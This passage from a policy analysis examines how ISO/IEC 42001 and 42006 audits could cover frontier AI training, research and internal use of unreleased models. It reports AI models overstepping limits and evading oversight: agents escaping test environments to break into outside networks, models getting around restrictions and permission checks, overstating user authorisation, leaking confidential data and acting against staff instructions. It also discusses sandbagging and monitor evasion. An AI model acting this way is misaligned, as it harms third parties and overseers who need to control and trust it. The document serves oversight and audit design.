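- **Security of a stated strength for the weights.** The guidance names model stealing as a threat to consider. It does not specify what kind of thief the company's defences should be able to stop, whether a curious employee or a foreign intelligence service. Annex D recommends combining the standard with ISO/IEC 27001, but that is also a management system standard and leaves the level of protection to the company.

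NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a table matching the outcomes in its AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One outcome is a decision on whether the development or deployment of a system should proceed. NIST matches it to the guidance on development processes, on verification and validation, and on responsible use. A developer could include such a decision in its development process, but none of the matching passages requires it to stop in any given circumstances.

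### Whether the company's own risk assessment can fill the gaps

A defender of the standard can reply that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't supposed to contain these things, because it has to suit hospitals and banks as well as frontier developers. A compute threshold would be irrelevant to most of them. A frontier developer that assesses its risks properly will find that it needs tests, thresholds and strong security. Clause 6.1.3 then requires it to identify any necessary controls that Annex A lacks and include them in its statement of applicability.

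This reply has force because the standard binds a developer to the controls it writes for itself. Suppose the developer's treatment plan requires testing a checkpoint every 30 days and pausing training if the model can break into a specified practice network. Clause 8.1 requires the developer to implement that control. If the training team skips the test on day 60, the company has failed to meet the standard, and clause 10.2 requires it to correct the failure and consider whether to remove the cause. A voluntary promise about a training run would not otherwise come with such a procedure.

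The developer also can't leave out risks at will, because Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". After the break-ins of 2026, it would be hard to call an assessment of cyber-capable agents valid if it never considered an escape from the test environment. An assessment that ignored theft of weights would also be hard to defend, since the guidance names that threat.

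But the developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It could identify the danger, decide that forecasts are good enough, and have its managers accept the remaining risk with no tests before day 90. It could also set a threshold for pausing, then have managers approve a higher one on day 59 if the model looks likely to cross the original on day 60. They would have to record the change and reassess the risk, but they could still accept it.

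A conscientious developer can use this standard to build what the reply describes, but the reply doesn't show that any particular certified developer has done so. To check that, a reader would need the developer's own risk criteria and treatment plan.

### Research without an exemption

Unlike some AI laws, ISO/IEC 42001 has no exemption for research. The vocabulary standard defines the discipline of AI as "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". Requirements that refer to AI in general, such as those on AI policy and AI risks, therefore apply naturally to research within the scope.

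By contrast, 34 of the 38 controls in Annex A refer to AI systems in their text, and the control on deployment does so in its title. The other three deal with reviewing the AI policy, assigning responsibilities and choosing data preparation methods. Control A.4.2 mentions AI systems but also covers "other AI-related activities", so it can apply to the resources used in any experiment. To apply most of the other controls, someone first has to identify an AI system, which is easier for some experiments than for others.

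The easiest case is **an experiment that supports a planned product**. Suppose researchers train 20 small models to choose the data mixture for the 90-day run. The planned chat service is the AI system and the experiment helps design it, so the results belong in the design record under control A.6.2.3 and in the explanation of data selection under A.7.3. The small models can count as tools, which the developer documents under A.4.4, even if nobody uses them for anything else. All these records would exist before day 1. They might contain little about rejected approaches, though, since the developer could record the reasons for its final choice without describing every failure.

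**An experiment with no product in view** is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher trains a small model with a new method, measures how quickly it learns, and deletes it. The model generates outputs during the measurement, and the researcher has set an objective, so the model could count as an AI system until it is deleted. The developer would then need requirements, a design record and an impact assessment for it. Annex B gives a business case, a customer request and government policy as examples of reasons for developing a system. It doesn't mention research done out of curiosity, but the examples don't exclude it.

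That reading brings the small model under the controls but may not cover the more important result. If the method works, the researcher now knows how to train a much more capable model with the same amount of computing. This finding remains after the small model is gone, and it is not an AI system on any reading. No control in Annex A clearly covers who may learn of the finding, whether the company may publish it, or whether someone should review it before another team applies it to a large run. The general risk assessment could cover these questions if the developer's objectives led the assessors to consider them. Otherwise, the controls would next apply when a team specified a new AI system that used the method.

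The third kind of experiment is **a test of a dangerous capability**. Researchers might take the day 60 checkpoint, remove its tendency to refuse, give it hacking tools and measure how far it gets in a simulated network. This setup is clearly an AI system, because the model acts on other computers to meet an objective the researchers set. If the checkpoint is also part of a planned product, the test can serve as verification under A.6.2.4.

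The fit is still awkward because most of the testing guidance is about whether a system does what the company intends. It recommends test data that represents the intended domain of use, whereas a search for dangerous capabilities looks for things nobody intends the product to do. The fit is awkward in NIST's table too. One outcome in NIST's framework is tracking risks that are hard to assess with current measurement methods, and NIST matches it to monitoring in operation, event logs and continual improvement. Monitoring and logs of a system in operation would come too late for a checkpoint still in training.

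Testing can also be dangerous, as the 2026 break-ins showed. Control A.6.2.4 covers what the developer tests and by what criteria, but doesn't specifically require it to isolate the test from the internet, though the treatment plan can. The controls on third parties are more useful when someone else runs the test environment. Control A.10.2 requires the company to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, and clause 8.1 requires it to control relevant processes that outsiders provide. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, so a written record of who had to block that access, and who had to check, might have prevented the incidents.

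The developer also couldn't sensibly write a separate risk assessment for every experiment. If each of the 400 researchers started one a week, they would start more than 5,000 during the 90-day run. A note to clause 6.1.1 allows the developer to consider AI systems in groups, and it could do the same with experiments. For example, it might assess all small experiments without internet access together and review larger ones individually. This is reasonable, but the groups would be based on what researchers know at the start. A small experiment that unexpectedly produced a powerful training method would stay in the low-risk group unless the researcher, or someone who read the results, asked for a new assessment.

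## Checking internal use of an unreleased model against the controls

Internal use fits the controls better than research does, because staff can't use a model until engineers have built it into a working AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 is also meant for organisations that use AI, whether or not they sell it. However, many of the controls depend on the model's intended use, which the developer itself describes and can describe very broadly.

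### Use of a company's own AI

ISO/IEC 42001 treats use and development equally. Control A.2.2 requires a policy "for the development or use of AI systems", and all three controls in area A.9 are about use. No control in Annex A mentions a training run or an experiment.

Area A.9 covers companies that use AI they developed themselves as well as those that buy it, such as a bank with a chatbot. The guidance on control A.9.2 recommends that a company decide which factors to consider before using an AI system, such as approvals, costs and legal requirements, whether the system is "developed by the organization itself or sourced from a third party". A frontier developer that uses its own model is both producer and user, so the controls for both roles are relevant to it.

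A developer might still try to avoid the controls on use (A.9) by naming only the roles of producer and provider. According to a note to clause 4.1, an organisation's roles can determine which controls apply and to what extent, so the developer could leave A.9 out of its statement of applicability. That would be hard to defend if hundreds of its staff used the model every day, because clause 4.1 also requires it to determine its role towards the AI systems it uses. The rest of this section assumes that the developer includes the whole company in its boundary and names internal use in its scope.

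### First access or release

The wording of most of the controls shows that they apply by the time staff first get access.

| Control | Wording on timing | When it starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | "throughout its life cycle" | Before first access |
| A.5.2 Impact assessment process | "throughout its life cycle" | Before first access |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | "prior to deployment" | Before first access, though a developer could argue for release |
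| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | "ongoing operation" | At first access |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | "at the minimum when the AI system is in use" | At first access, at the latest |
| A.9.2 to A.9.4 Responsible use, objectives, intended use | "use" | At first access |

Deployment is the doubtful case, because clause 3 of the standard doesn't define it. The guidance describes deployment as a move from the environment where engineers built the system to the one where it runs, for example from the company's premises to the cloud. That fits a model for staff as well as one for customers. The life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 also puts deployment before operation, so a model that staff use every day must already have been deployed. A developer could still argue that it deploys a model only when customers receive it. The guidance gives this some support by discussing requirements "prior to release and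 deployment" together and calling them "release criteria".

The timing matters because A.6.2.5 is the only control in the table under which the model must meet certain requirements before people get access to it. If A.6.2.5 applied only at release, the invented developer would not need a deployment plan until day 211, after 120 days of internal use.

If auditors applied A.6.2.5 only at release, it would never apply to some models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and did not plan to release it. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for internal use, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. An auditor who applied A.6.2.5 at first access could ask which requirements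 Model 2 had to meet before staff used it.

### A review before internal use

Anthropic held a review of this kind in February 2026, before it gave staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Mythos Preview system card, once tests during training suggested that an early version of a previous model was ready, staff could use it, including as a coding agent inside the company's systems. Mythos Preview had advanced so much during training that Anthropic did not allow its use as a coding agent for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

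The group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. It replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get the model to steal model weights or cryptographic keys, which it refused to do. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on 24 February.

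The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic later acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions internally, it had not known how much risk they posed. Long agent sessions are hard to simulate, and rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of them. A small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and the 24-hour limit encouraged them to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with more tests inside the tools that staff use.

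Such a review would be good evidence under A.6.2.5. An auditor could compare the date of the recommendation with the date access opened, see who approved it, and check whether the company made the improvements it had identified. But the control doesn't require a separate review. A developer could set "passes the tests run during training" as its only requirement, which is close to what Anthropic did before Mythos Preview, and still conform. The review also doesn't show that Anthropic's certificate covers internal use, since a company can conduct such a review outside its certified scope.

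Returning a model to service after a suspension, as with OpenAI's long-running model, is best treated as a deployment too. Under A.6.2.5, the developer should then document the requirements the model must meet before staff can use it again.

### What counts as intended use

Control A.9.4 requires the company to ensure that staff use the AI system according to its intended uses and its documentation. The standard doesn't set how specific the description of intended use must be, so how much the control restricts staff depends on what the company has written. If the invented developer describes the intended use as "suggesting code for an engineer to review", staff who ask the model to sort invoices are breaking the rule. If the description is "supporting the company's work", almost any use conforms.

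An unreleased model may also have very little documentation, because companies write most of it for customers. Control A.8.2 requires the company to give users the necessary information, and for now the users are its own staff. The first 50 staff to use the model should therefore receive instructions on day 1, even if only a page. These could list what the model is for, which data staff may give it and which actions need approval.

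A.9.4 is less useful when staff follow the rules and the model doesn't. OpenAI's staff were using their long-running model for its intended purpose when it posted results on GitHub against their instructions. A developer has to rely more on human oversight and monitoring to deal with behaviour like this.

Control A.9.3 requires only that the developer document its objectives for responsible use. The guidance gives examples, including safety, reliability and accountability, but lets the developer choose. On oversight, the guidance recommends deciding at which stages people should be involved. It also suggests giving reviewers the authority to override the system's decisions and considering whether automated decisions are appropriate. For a coding agent, the developer could require a person's approval before the agent starts an experiment or changes shared code.

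### Monitoring and logs

Control A.6.2.6 requires the developer to define what the system needs for ongoing operation, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Most of the guidance on monitoring is about performance, such as error rates, task success and changes in input data. A monitor built on these examples would detect a model that writes bad code, but might not detect one that gets around a permission check and then writes good code.

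The guidance recommends considering whether unanticipated uses are appropriate and identifying threats such as model stealing. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview describes the missing risk more directly, as that of a model with powerful access exploiting, manipulating or tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from within. If the hypothetical developer decides to reduce this risk, monitoring for evasion is an obvious control to add.

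Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists two kinds of monitoring that an auditor could check for: automated review of how staff use its coding agent Claude Code, and monitoring of proposed code changes. During internal use of Mythos Preview, mostly of its earlier versions, the automated review found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model responses). In fewer than 0.0002%, the model put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to a colleague. Anthropic added safeguards against this. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in all.

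Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports similar behaviour in a later model, which sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in internal use, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. It also very rarely started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases again made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

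Such percentages cover only what the company monitors. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August risk report includes a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The 5.1 model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An auditor should therefore ask what share of internal use the company monitors, as well as what the monitoring found.

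Control A.6.2.8, on event logs, has the clearest timing because it requires logs whenever the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording when someone uses the system and any outputs outside the expected range. This suits a chat assistant, whose outputs are its answers. For an agent, the developer also needs a record of the commands it ran, the files it opened and the permissions it had, none of which the control specifies. The developer also decides how long to keep the logs. If it deleted them after 30 days, the records of the first 90 days of internal use would be gone before release.

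### Concerns from staff and harm to outsiders

Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the company's role with respect to an AI system throughout its life cycle. An engineer could use it before day 1 to object that the model isn't ready for staff, or later to report that an agent has too much access. The guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reports, protection from reprisals, qualified investigators with suitable powers, and a way to escalate reports to management. The process should be open to contractors as well as employees.

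It is hard to stay anonymous when only 50 people use the model, because the details of a concern may reveal who raised it. The standard also doesn't require anyone to pass concerns to a regulator, so the process can end inside the company, and the managers who approved the internal use may be the ones who decide what to do about the concern.

People outside the company have even less influence, and the impact assessment is the main place where the developer has to consider them. Clause 6.1.4 doesn't limit the assessment to customers or staff, but the guidance recommends assessing impacts based on the system's intended purpose and use, and it highlights the people who use the system or whose personal data it processes. For an internal coding assistant, an assessor who followed this guidance might write about workers' privacy and the effect on their jobs, but might overlook the operator of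 an unrelated website that an agent could break into.

The assessor could include that operator because clause 6.1.4 also covers foreseeable misuse, although "misuse" most naturally means something a person does with the system. The guidance on documenting assessments is a better basis, because it suggests recording "predictable failures" and their potential impact. After the break-ins of 2026, an agent that leaves its environment and attacks someone else's computers is a predictable failure, at least for a model that is good at hacking.

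If such harm occurred, the controls on information would help the victim only a little. Control A.8.3 requires the developer to give interested parties, including anyone the system affects, a way to report adverse impacts. But the victim may not know whose model caused the harm, or that the model exists. Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but here the users are the developer's own staff. Whether the developer must tell the victim depends on its reporting obligations, which A.8.5 requires it to work out and which come mostly from laws and contracts.

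### The 120 days of internal use

Suppose the invented developer begins internal use on day 91 of the project by giving the model to 50 staff as a coding assistant. On day 40 of internal use, it lets the model act as an agent that can start experiments. On day 90 of internal use, it extends access to 900 staff.

| Day of internal use | Day of the project | What changes | What the developer should do |
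|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 50 staff get a coding assistant | Complete risk and impact assessments and meet the deployment requirements beforehand |
| 40 | 130 | The same staff get an agent that can start experiments | Reopen both assessments |
| 90 | 180 | 900 staff get the agent | Treat as routine only if the day 40 assessments allowed for it |

The change on day 40 should lead the company to reopen its risk assessment. Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to determine its risks according to the system's intended use and application context, both of which have changed. The guidance on A.5.2 also gives a significant change in the level of automation as a possible reason for an impact assessment. Until day 40, an engineer reads each suggestion before anything happens, so a bad one wastes a few minutes. After that, the agent can occupy processors or run faulty code on a shared cluster before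 anyone reads what it wrote.

This change is also easy to overlook. The model's parameters may be the same as on day 39, the users are the same 50 people, and an engineer may only need to change a setting. A developer that reopened its assessments only for a new model or a large increase in users would do so on day 90 but not on day 40.

**The expansion on day 90** looks like a bigger change but could be treated as routine. The number of users rises 18-fold, while the agent's abilities, permissions and purpose stay the same. The guidance doesn't list the number of users among the reasons for a new assessment.

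There are still two reasons to look again. The developer has 800 people in training, infrastructure and research, so at least 100 of the 900 users must work in product or other departments. They may give the agent customers' data or personnel files, and the guidance does list a significant change in the sensitivity of data. There could also be more incidents than the staff can handle. If each user received 200 responses a day and 0.01% of them involved an attempt to get around a restriction, there would be one attempt a day with 50 users and 18 a day with 900. A security team that could investigate one attempt a day might have to choose which of the 18 to investigate.

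The developer can settle in advance which expansions of access are significant by stating in the day 40 assessment how many users, what kinds of data and how many incidents it assumes. Expansion within those limits is then routine, and exceeding any of them reopens the assessment. Without stated limits, the staff who want to expand access will probably decide whether the change is significant. If the developer waited until release to assess anything, the agent would already have been able to start experiments for 81 days.

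### A model that changes every week

The example so far has assumed that the model stays the same, but training continues throughout the 120 days. If engineers give staff a new version every week, staff will receive 17 updates after the first version. According to the guidance on A.6.2.5, a company can deploy a model separately from its software. Replacing the model behind an unchanged chat window can therefore count as a deployment. The guidance on A.6.2.6 recommends a process for updates that covers the components affected, the schedule and what to tell users.

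A full impact assessment every week would be impractical, and staff would soon be copying the previous one. A short, fixed set of tests for each version is more realistic, with a full assessment when the results cross a limit. The developer has to choose carefully which earlier version to compare each new one with. Suppose a score for hacking ability rises by 2 points with each update, and the developer reopens its assessment after a rise of 5 points. It will reopen the assessment at the third update if it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. If it uses the previous week's version instead, it will never reopen the assessment, even after 17 updates have raised the score by 34 points.

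Updates can also make a model safer. Nearly all significant incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed its training several times in response. But the 24-hour review covered only the first version ready for staff, so it could not show how later versions would behave. An auditor should ask for the test results of several versions, chosen from different weeks.

### Versions with fewer safeguards

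Staff may also use versions of the model that customers would never receive. Anthropic's system cards mention a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company uses in some tests of what the model can do.

On a plain reading, the controls apply to every version that staff can use, because each is part of an AI system. The standard lets the developer assess similar systems as a group, but a version that complies with any request is hardly similar to one that refuses harmful requests. The version that never refuses needs its own intended use under A.9.4, such as "capability tests by named staff in an isolated environment". A researcher who used it for everyday coding because it refused less often would then be breaking a written rule.

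A developer could also weaken the controls for such a version openly. A note to clause 6.1.3 lets a company justify leaving out control objectives for specific AI systems. For instance, the developer might exclude event logs for its test models because the logs would contain dangerous information. An auditor would at least see the justification and could question it.

Exceptions for internal use can extend beyond their intended scope. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that a setting meant only for internal use switched off the company's bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. The setting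 also switched off logging of what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts to find those exchanges.

The transcripts might have been enough to satisfy A.6.2.8, which requires event logs but does not specify how to review them. Control A.9.4 would have been more useful if the documentation had defined "internal" as the company's own employees. An audit of who had access would then have shown that the setting reached tens of thousands of people who were not employees.

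## What an auditor can verify inside the scope

If a certificate names training runs, research and internal use, an outsider can infer that auditors examined some evidence of how the developer manages this work and found that the developer broadly follows its own procedures. The certificate is much weaker evidence that those procedures are good enough for a frontier model. Auditors see only a sample of the evidence, and perhaps none of them has trained a large model.

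### From documents to practice

In stage 1 of the first audit, the auditors mostly study how the developer has designed its management system. They would read its risk assessment, its treatment plan and its procedure for approving a pretraining run. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certification body, describes a first visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. The certification body must tell the client what further records it may want in stage 2, so the training team would know in advance that auditors might ask for its logs.

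In stage 2, auditors check whether people work as the documents describe. The rules that NABCB reproduces list interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as ways to gather evidence. At the invented developer, auditors could interview the engineer authorized to pause a run, watch someone request access to a checkpoint, and compare the signed decision from day 60 with that day's test results. Stage 2 lasts from three days to nine or more, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

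Auditors may miss a training run because, after certification, they normally visit only once a year. The developer's whole project, from the start of pretraining to release on day 211, fits between two annual visits. Auditors would then have to rely on records and on what staff remember. A certification body can also audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or respond to a change at the client, but a new training run would lead to such a visit only if the certification body considered the change important enough.

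ISO/IEC 42006 provides another way to time an audit to coincide with a training run. According to JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a draft of the Japanese edition, the certification body must arrange extra surveillance with the client if the management system covers AI systems that are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes. The certification body and client can agree that changes in certain parameters will trigger an additional audit. For example, a developer could propose using a model's score for hacking ability. But the examples of sensitive purposes are health, safety-critical uses and effects on individual rights, so a developer could dispute whether the requirement applies to an unreleased general-purpose model.

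Auditors must tie each nonconformity, or failure to meet the standard, to a specific requirement. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities, but for minor ones it only has to accept the client's plan to correct them. A newly certified developer may therefore still have known faults, such as a missing signature on an approval.

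One objective of an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 is to ensure that the developer has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment, so auditors have to do more than compare records with procedures. An auditor could object if the developer listed dangerous capabilities as a serious risk but planned no tests before day 90. That objection would be harder to sustain if the developer's own criteria allowed it to accept the risk. The auditor also could not tell the developer which test to use, because of the ban on advice.

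| The developer's own rule | Evidence auditors can check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test a checkpoint every 30 days | Dated results; an interview with the tester | Whether the test would reveal a dangerous ability |
| Pause training above a set score | The limit, the score and the signed decision | Whether the limit is low enough |
| Restrict access to weights | The access list, logs and a refused request | Whether a skilled thief could get in |
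| Review large experiments before they start | A sample of reviews | Whether staff ran experiments without registering them |
| Monitor internal use | The share of sessions covered; how staff handled alerts | Whether the model evaded the monitor |

Certifying the model itself would require a different kind of scheme. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains that certification of a management system can form part of a scheme for certifying products, processes or services. Such a scheme could specify tests that a model must pass, which the management system certificate alone does not include, and use the certificate to avoid repeating work.

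### What a sample can reveal

The rules require "appropriate sampling" but don't set a sample size. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the client that the audit evidence came from a sample and is therefore somewhat uncertain. The audit report must include a similar disclaimer.

An auditor who checks a random sample of records will probably find a widespread failure but can easily miss a rare one. Suppose the training team logged 300 changes during the 90-day run, and the auditor checks 30 of them for approval. If the team skipped approval for 30 changes, the auditor has only about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If it skipped approval for three, that chance rises to about 73%. One of those three could have been an important change, such as an alteration to how the team rewards the model.

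The problem is greater for internal use. If 0.01% of a model's responses included an attempt to get around a restriction, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain none about 90% of the time. The auditors would learn more by testing the company's own monitoring. They could ask what proportion of sessions it covers, choose several past alerts, and follow each one from detection to decision.

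To check research, auditors first need a complete list of experiments to sample from. If they choose 20 from the research department's register, they will miss any unregistered experiment. They could compare the register with the computing clusters' usage records, which should show any job that used many processors. They could still miss a small experiment, even if it produced an important training method.

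The developer also has some influence over what the auditors see. It receives the audit plan and agrees the dates in advance, and a company guide normally accompanies each auditor. Auditors need someone to show them around, and the rules forbid guides to interfere. But sampling would lose much of its value if auditors let the guide choose the examples.

### Records the developer won't show

A frontier developer has commercial and security reasons to withhold much of this work, even from auditors bound to confidentiality. Clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask the client, before the certification audit, to report any relevant information the client can't share because it is confidential or sensitive. The clause's examples include source code, raw data, and records of how well controls work.

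The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client arranges suitable access. The two must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

Auditors can do without many of a developer's secrets. They don't need a copy of the weights to check who can open them, or the full training data to check that someone recorded its sources. But without test results, they can't always check whether a developer followed its own rules. Suppose the invented developer has a rule to pause training if a checkpoint scores above a certain limit, but withholds both the limit and the score. The auditors could confirm that a test took place on day 60 and that the right manager signed the decision to continue, but not that the developer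 followed its rule, because the manager might have signed despite a score above the limit.

A certification body that took the clause seriously would insist on seeing both numbers. The developer could show them on its own screen in a closed room, without letting the auditors keep a copy. Secret research may need a similar arrangement, since even an experiment's title could reveal a new method. The auditors could inspect the register on site and refer to each experiment by a number in their notes.

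Clause 8.4.2 doesn't specify how much a client may withhold before an audit becomes inadequate. Because the client pays the certification body, that body has a commercial reason to be lenient, although the rules require it to resist such pressure and the accreditation body can review its work. A certificate doesn't have to list what the auditors did not see, so a customer who wants to rely on it as evidence about training or research would need to ask the developer what it withheld.

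Confidentiality also limits what auditors can do with a discovery. If they find signs of an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body, which may change or end the audit. But the certification body normally can't tell anyone else unless the client consents in writing or the law requires it. Auditors who found that a developer's agents had broken into another company might be unable to warn that company themselves.

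### Who carries out the audit

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

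A former data protection officer who had spent a year on a company's customer service chatbot could meet the work requirement. Team leaders need further auditing experience, but until the end of 2027 information security audits can count instead of AI audits. A leader with that background may be very good at checking who has access to model weights but know little about how training changes a model's behaviour.

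The rules set requirements for the whole audit team, so members can make up for gaps in each other's knowledge. Between them, they must know about machine learning, software development and all the controls in Annex A. They must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the responsible part of the management system. The certification body must also decide what the team should know about the client's technical field. ISO/IEC 42006 gives natural language processing as one example of a field, which is broad enough that it could include both a frontier model and a spam filter.

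An audit team that met only the minimum requirements could check a frontier training run's approvals, access lists, change logs and test dates. It would probably struggle to judge whether a test of hacking ability was difficult enough, whether the developer's forecast of capabilities was credible, or whether the model had deliberately underperformed. These questions matter because auditors have to determine whether the management system is effective.

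The certification body can fill this gap with a technical expert, who advises the auditors but may not act as an auditor. An auditor must accompany the expert, and the client must agree to the expert's role beforehand. The certification body may not outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another organisation, such as a laboratory that tests models, but it may contract an individual who works for such an organisation.

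An independent expert could be hard to find because most people who have trained very large models have worked for the few companies that build them. A suitable expert may therefore be a competitor's employee or a former colleague of the people under audit. External experts must tell the certification body about any past or present relationship with the client. Academics and staff of testing organisations are alternatives, but they may know more about evaluating models than about running a large training cluster. The audit report names the people who accompanied the auditors, so a customer with access to it can see whether an expert took part.

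### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets a binding method for calculating audit time, and Annex B gives examples. The Japanese draft includes the full table of figures. Japan adopted the final version in August 2026, and JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026) confirms that its technical content is the same as the international standard's. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American accounting firm Sensiba, gives matching figures for organisations with up to 175 people.

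The calculation of audit time starts with the organisation's roles and the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. The result is in auditor days, each of which is eight hours of one auditor's time. The total for a first audit includes planning the audit and writing the report, but at least 70% of it should normally go to examining the client's work, in person or remotely.

| People at the invented developer | Provider only | Producer only | Several roles |
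|---|---|---|---|
| Product staff: 500 | 11 days | 16.5 days | 22 days |
| Whole company: 1,300 or 1,500 | 13 days | 19.5 days | 26 days |

The company has 1,500 staff, but 200 of them do other work and may have no part in the AI life cycle. Including or excluding them makes no difference, because 1,500 and 1,300 both fall in the table's row for 1,176 to 1,550 people.

The audit would therefore start from 11 auditor days for a certificate covering the product department as a provider, and from 26 for one covering the whole company as producer, provider and user. Most of the difference comes from the additional roles, since adding the other 1,000 staff without changing the roles would add only two to four days. A wider scope gives auditors access to more of the company but less time for each part.

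The certification body must consider five other factors before using these figures: the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive systems, outside contracts, and controls beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Annex B shows two ways to do this, one of which adds days for each factor. Suppose the developer is subject to two regulatory frameworks and has five similar AI systems, none of them high-risk, 15 outside contracts and ten controls beyond Annex A. Under that method, the second framework, the contracts and the extra controls each add one day, bringing the totals to 14 days for the product department as a provider and 29 days for the whole company.

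The other method multiplies the starting figure by a percentage, as in a calculation described by NSAI, Ireland's standards body. The adjustment in Annex B ranges from a 30% reduction to a 100% increase, so the first audit of the whole company could take up to 52 auditor days. Annual surveillance should take about a third as long as the first audit, and recertification at least two thirds as long as a new first audit would.

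Neither method includes the size of a training run or the capability of a model as a separate factor. The annex requires certification bodies to consider how AI systems affect individuals and society, which could justify more time. But under the first method, each additional control adds only a tenth of a day (48 minutes), up to two days for all additional controls combined. A frontier developer's most important safeguards, such as checkpoint tests and conditions for pausing a run, may be additional controls.

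The first method could also make audits of research impractically long. Its starting figure covers up to five AI systems, and each further system adds one to two days. If researchers trained 20 small models and the certification body counted each as a separate system, those models alone would add at least 15 days. The certification body and its client therefore both have a reason to treat experiments as a group, even when some should be examined individually.

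Hiring a technical expert may not add time to an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't count technical experts' time toward the required length of an audit, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes its figures as covering the work of the auditors and any experts on site. If a certification body followed ISO/IEC 42006, three days of an expert's time could leave three fewer days for the auditors.

### Whether certification changes what companies do

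ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for good studies of its effects, but researchers have studied older management system standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards.

The comparison with similar companies makes this better evidence than a survey of satisfied certificate holders. Still, well-run companies may have been more likely both to adopt the standard and to survive. Survival is also only indirect evidence of conduct, since a company can do well commercially without becoming more careful.

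Research on workplace safety more directly addresses whether certification reduces harm. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 listed American manufacturers certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Certification led to significant improvements in safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability compared with what would otherwise have been expected. The gains were larger at companies whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects others. However, some certified companies in other countries have had no clear fall in injuries.

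A large training run is also complex and tightly coupled, which is some reason to expect certification to help. But factories have long experience with injuries and know many ways to prevent them, and injuries happen often enough for a manager to see whether a new procedure works. An AI developer may never have had its model weights stolen, and the harm from an escaped agent may fall on another company. The safety results are therefore better evidence that a management system can improve routine work, such as keeping access lists up to date, than that it can prevent a rare disaster.

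A company can obtain a certificate without changing how it works, by preparing documents for the auditors and ignoring them for the rest of the year. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, note that these safety standards require only certain processes and procedures, so certification doesn't necessarily mean better safety. Auditors can look for signs that the documents aren't used. If staff created all the approvals for a 90-day training run during the week before the auditors' visit, they can't have controlled the run. Auditors are less likely to detect a manager who signs every approval on time without reading it.

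To find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes conduct, researchers would need to know which developers are certified and how many incidents each has had. An earlier version of the safety study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined certification companies' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Researchers have no comparable data on incidents in training, research and internal use, which usually become known only when the developer finds and discloses them. A certified developer with good monitoring might therefore report more incidents than an uncertified one that never looked, and appear more dangerous.

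## How to write a scope that includes these activities

To bring training, research and internal use under its certificate, a developer has to name them in the scope and then add the controls that Annex A lacks. The best place to start is the law, because some legal duties begin before release and clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to decide which of them its management system will address.

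### Legal duties and clause 4.2

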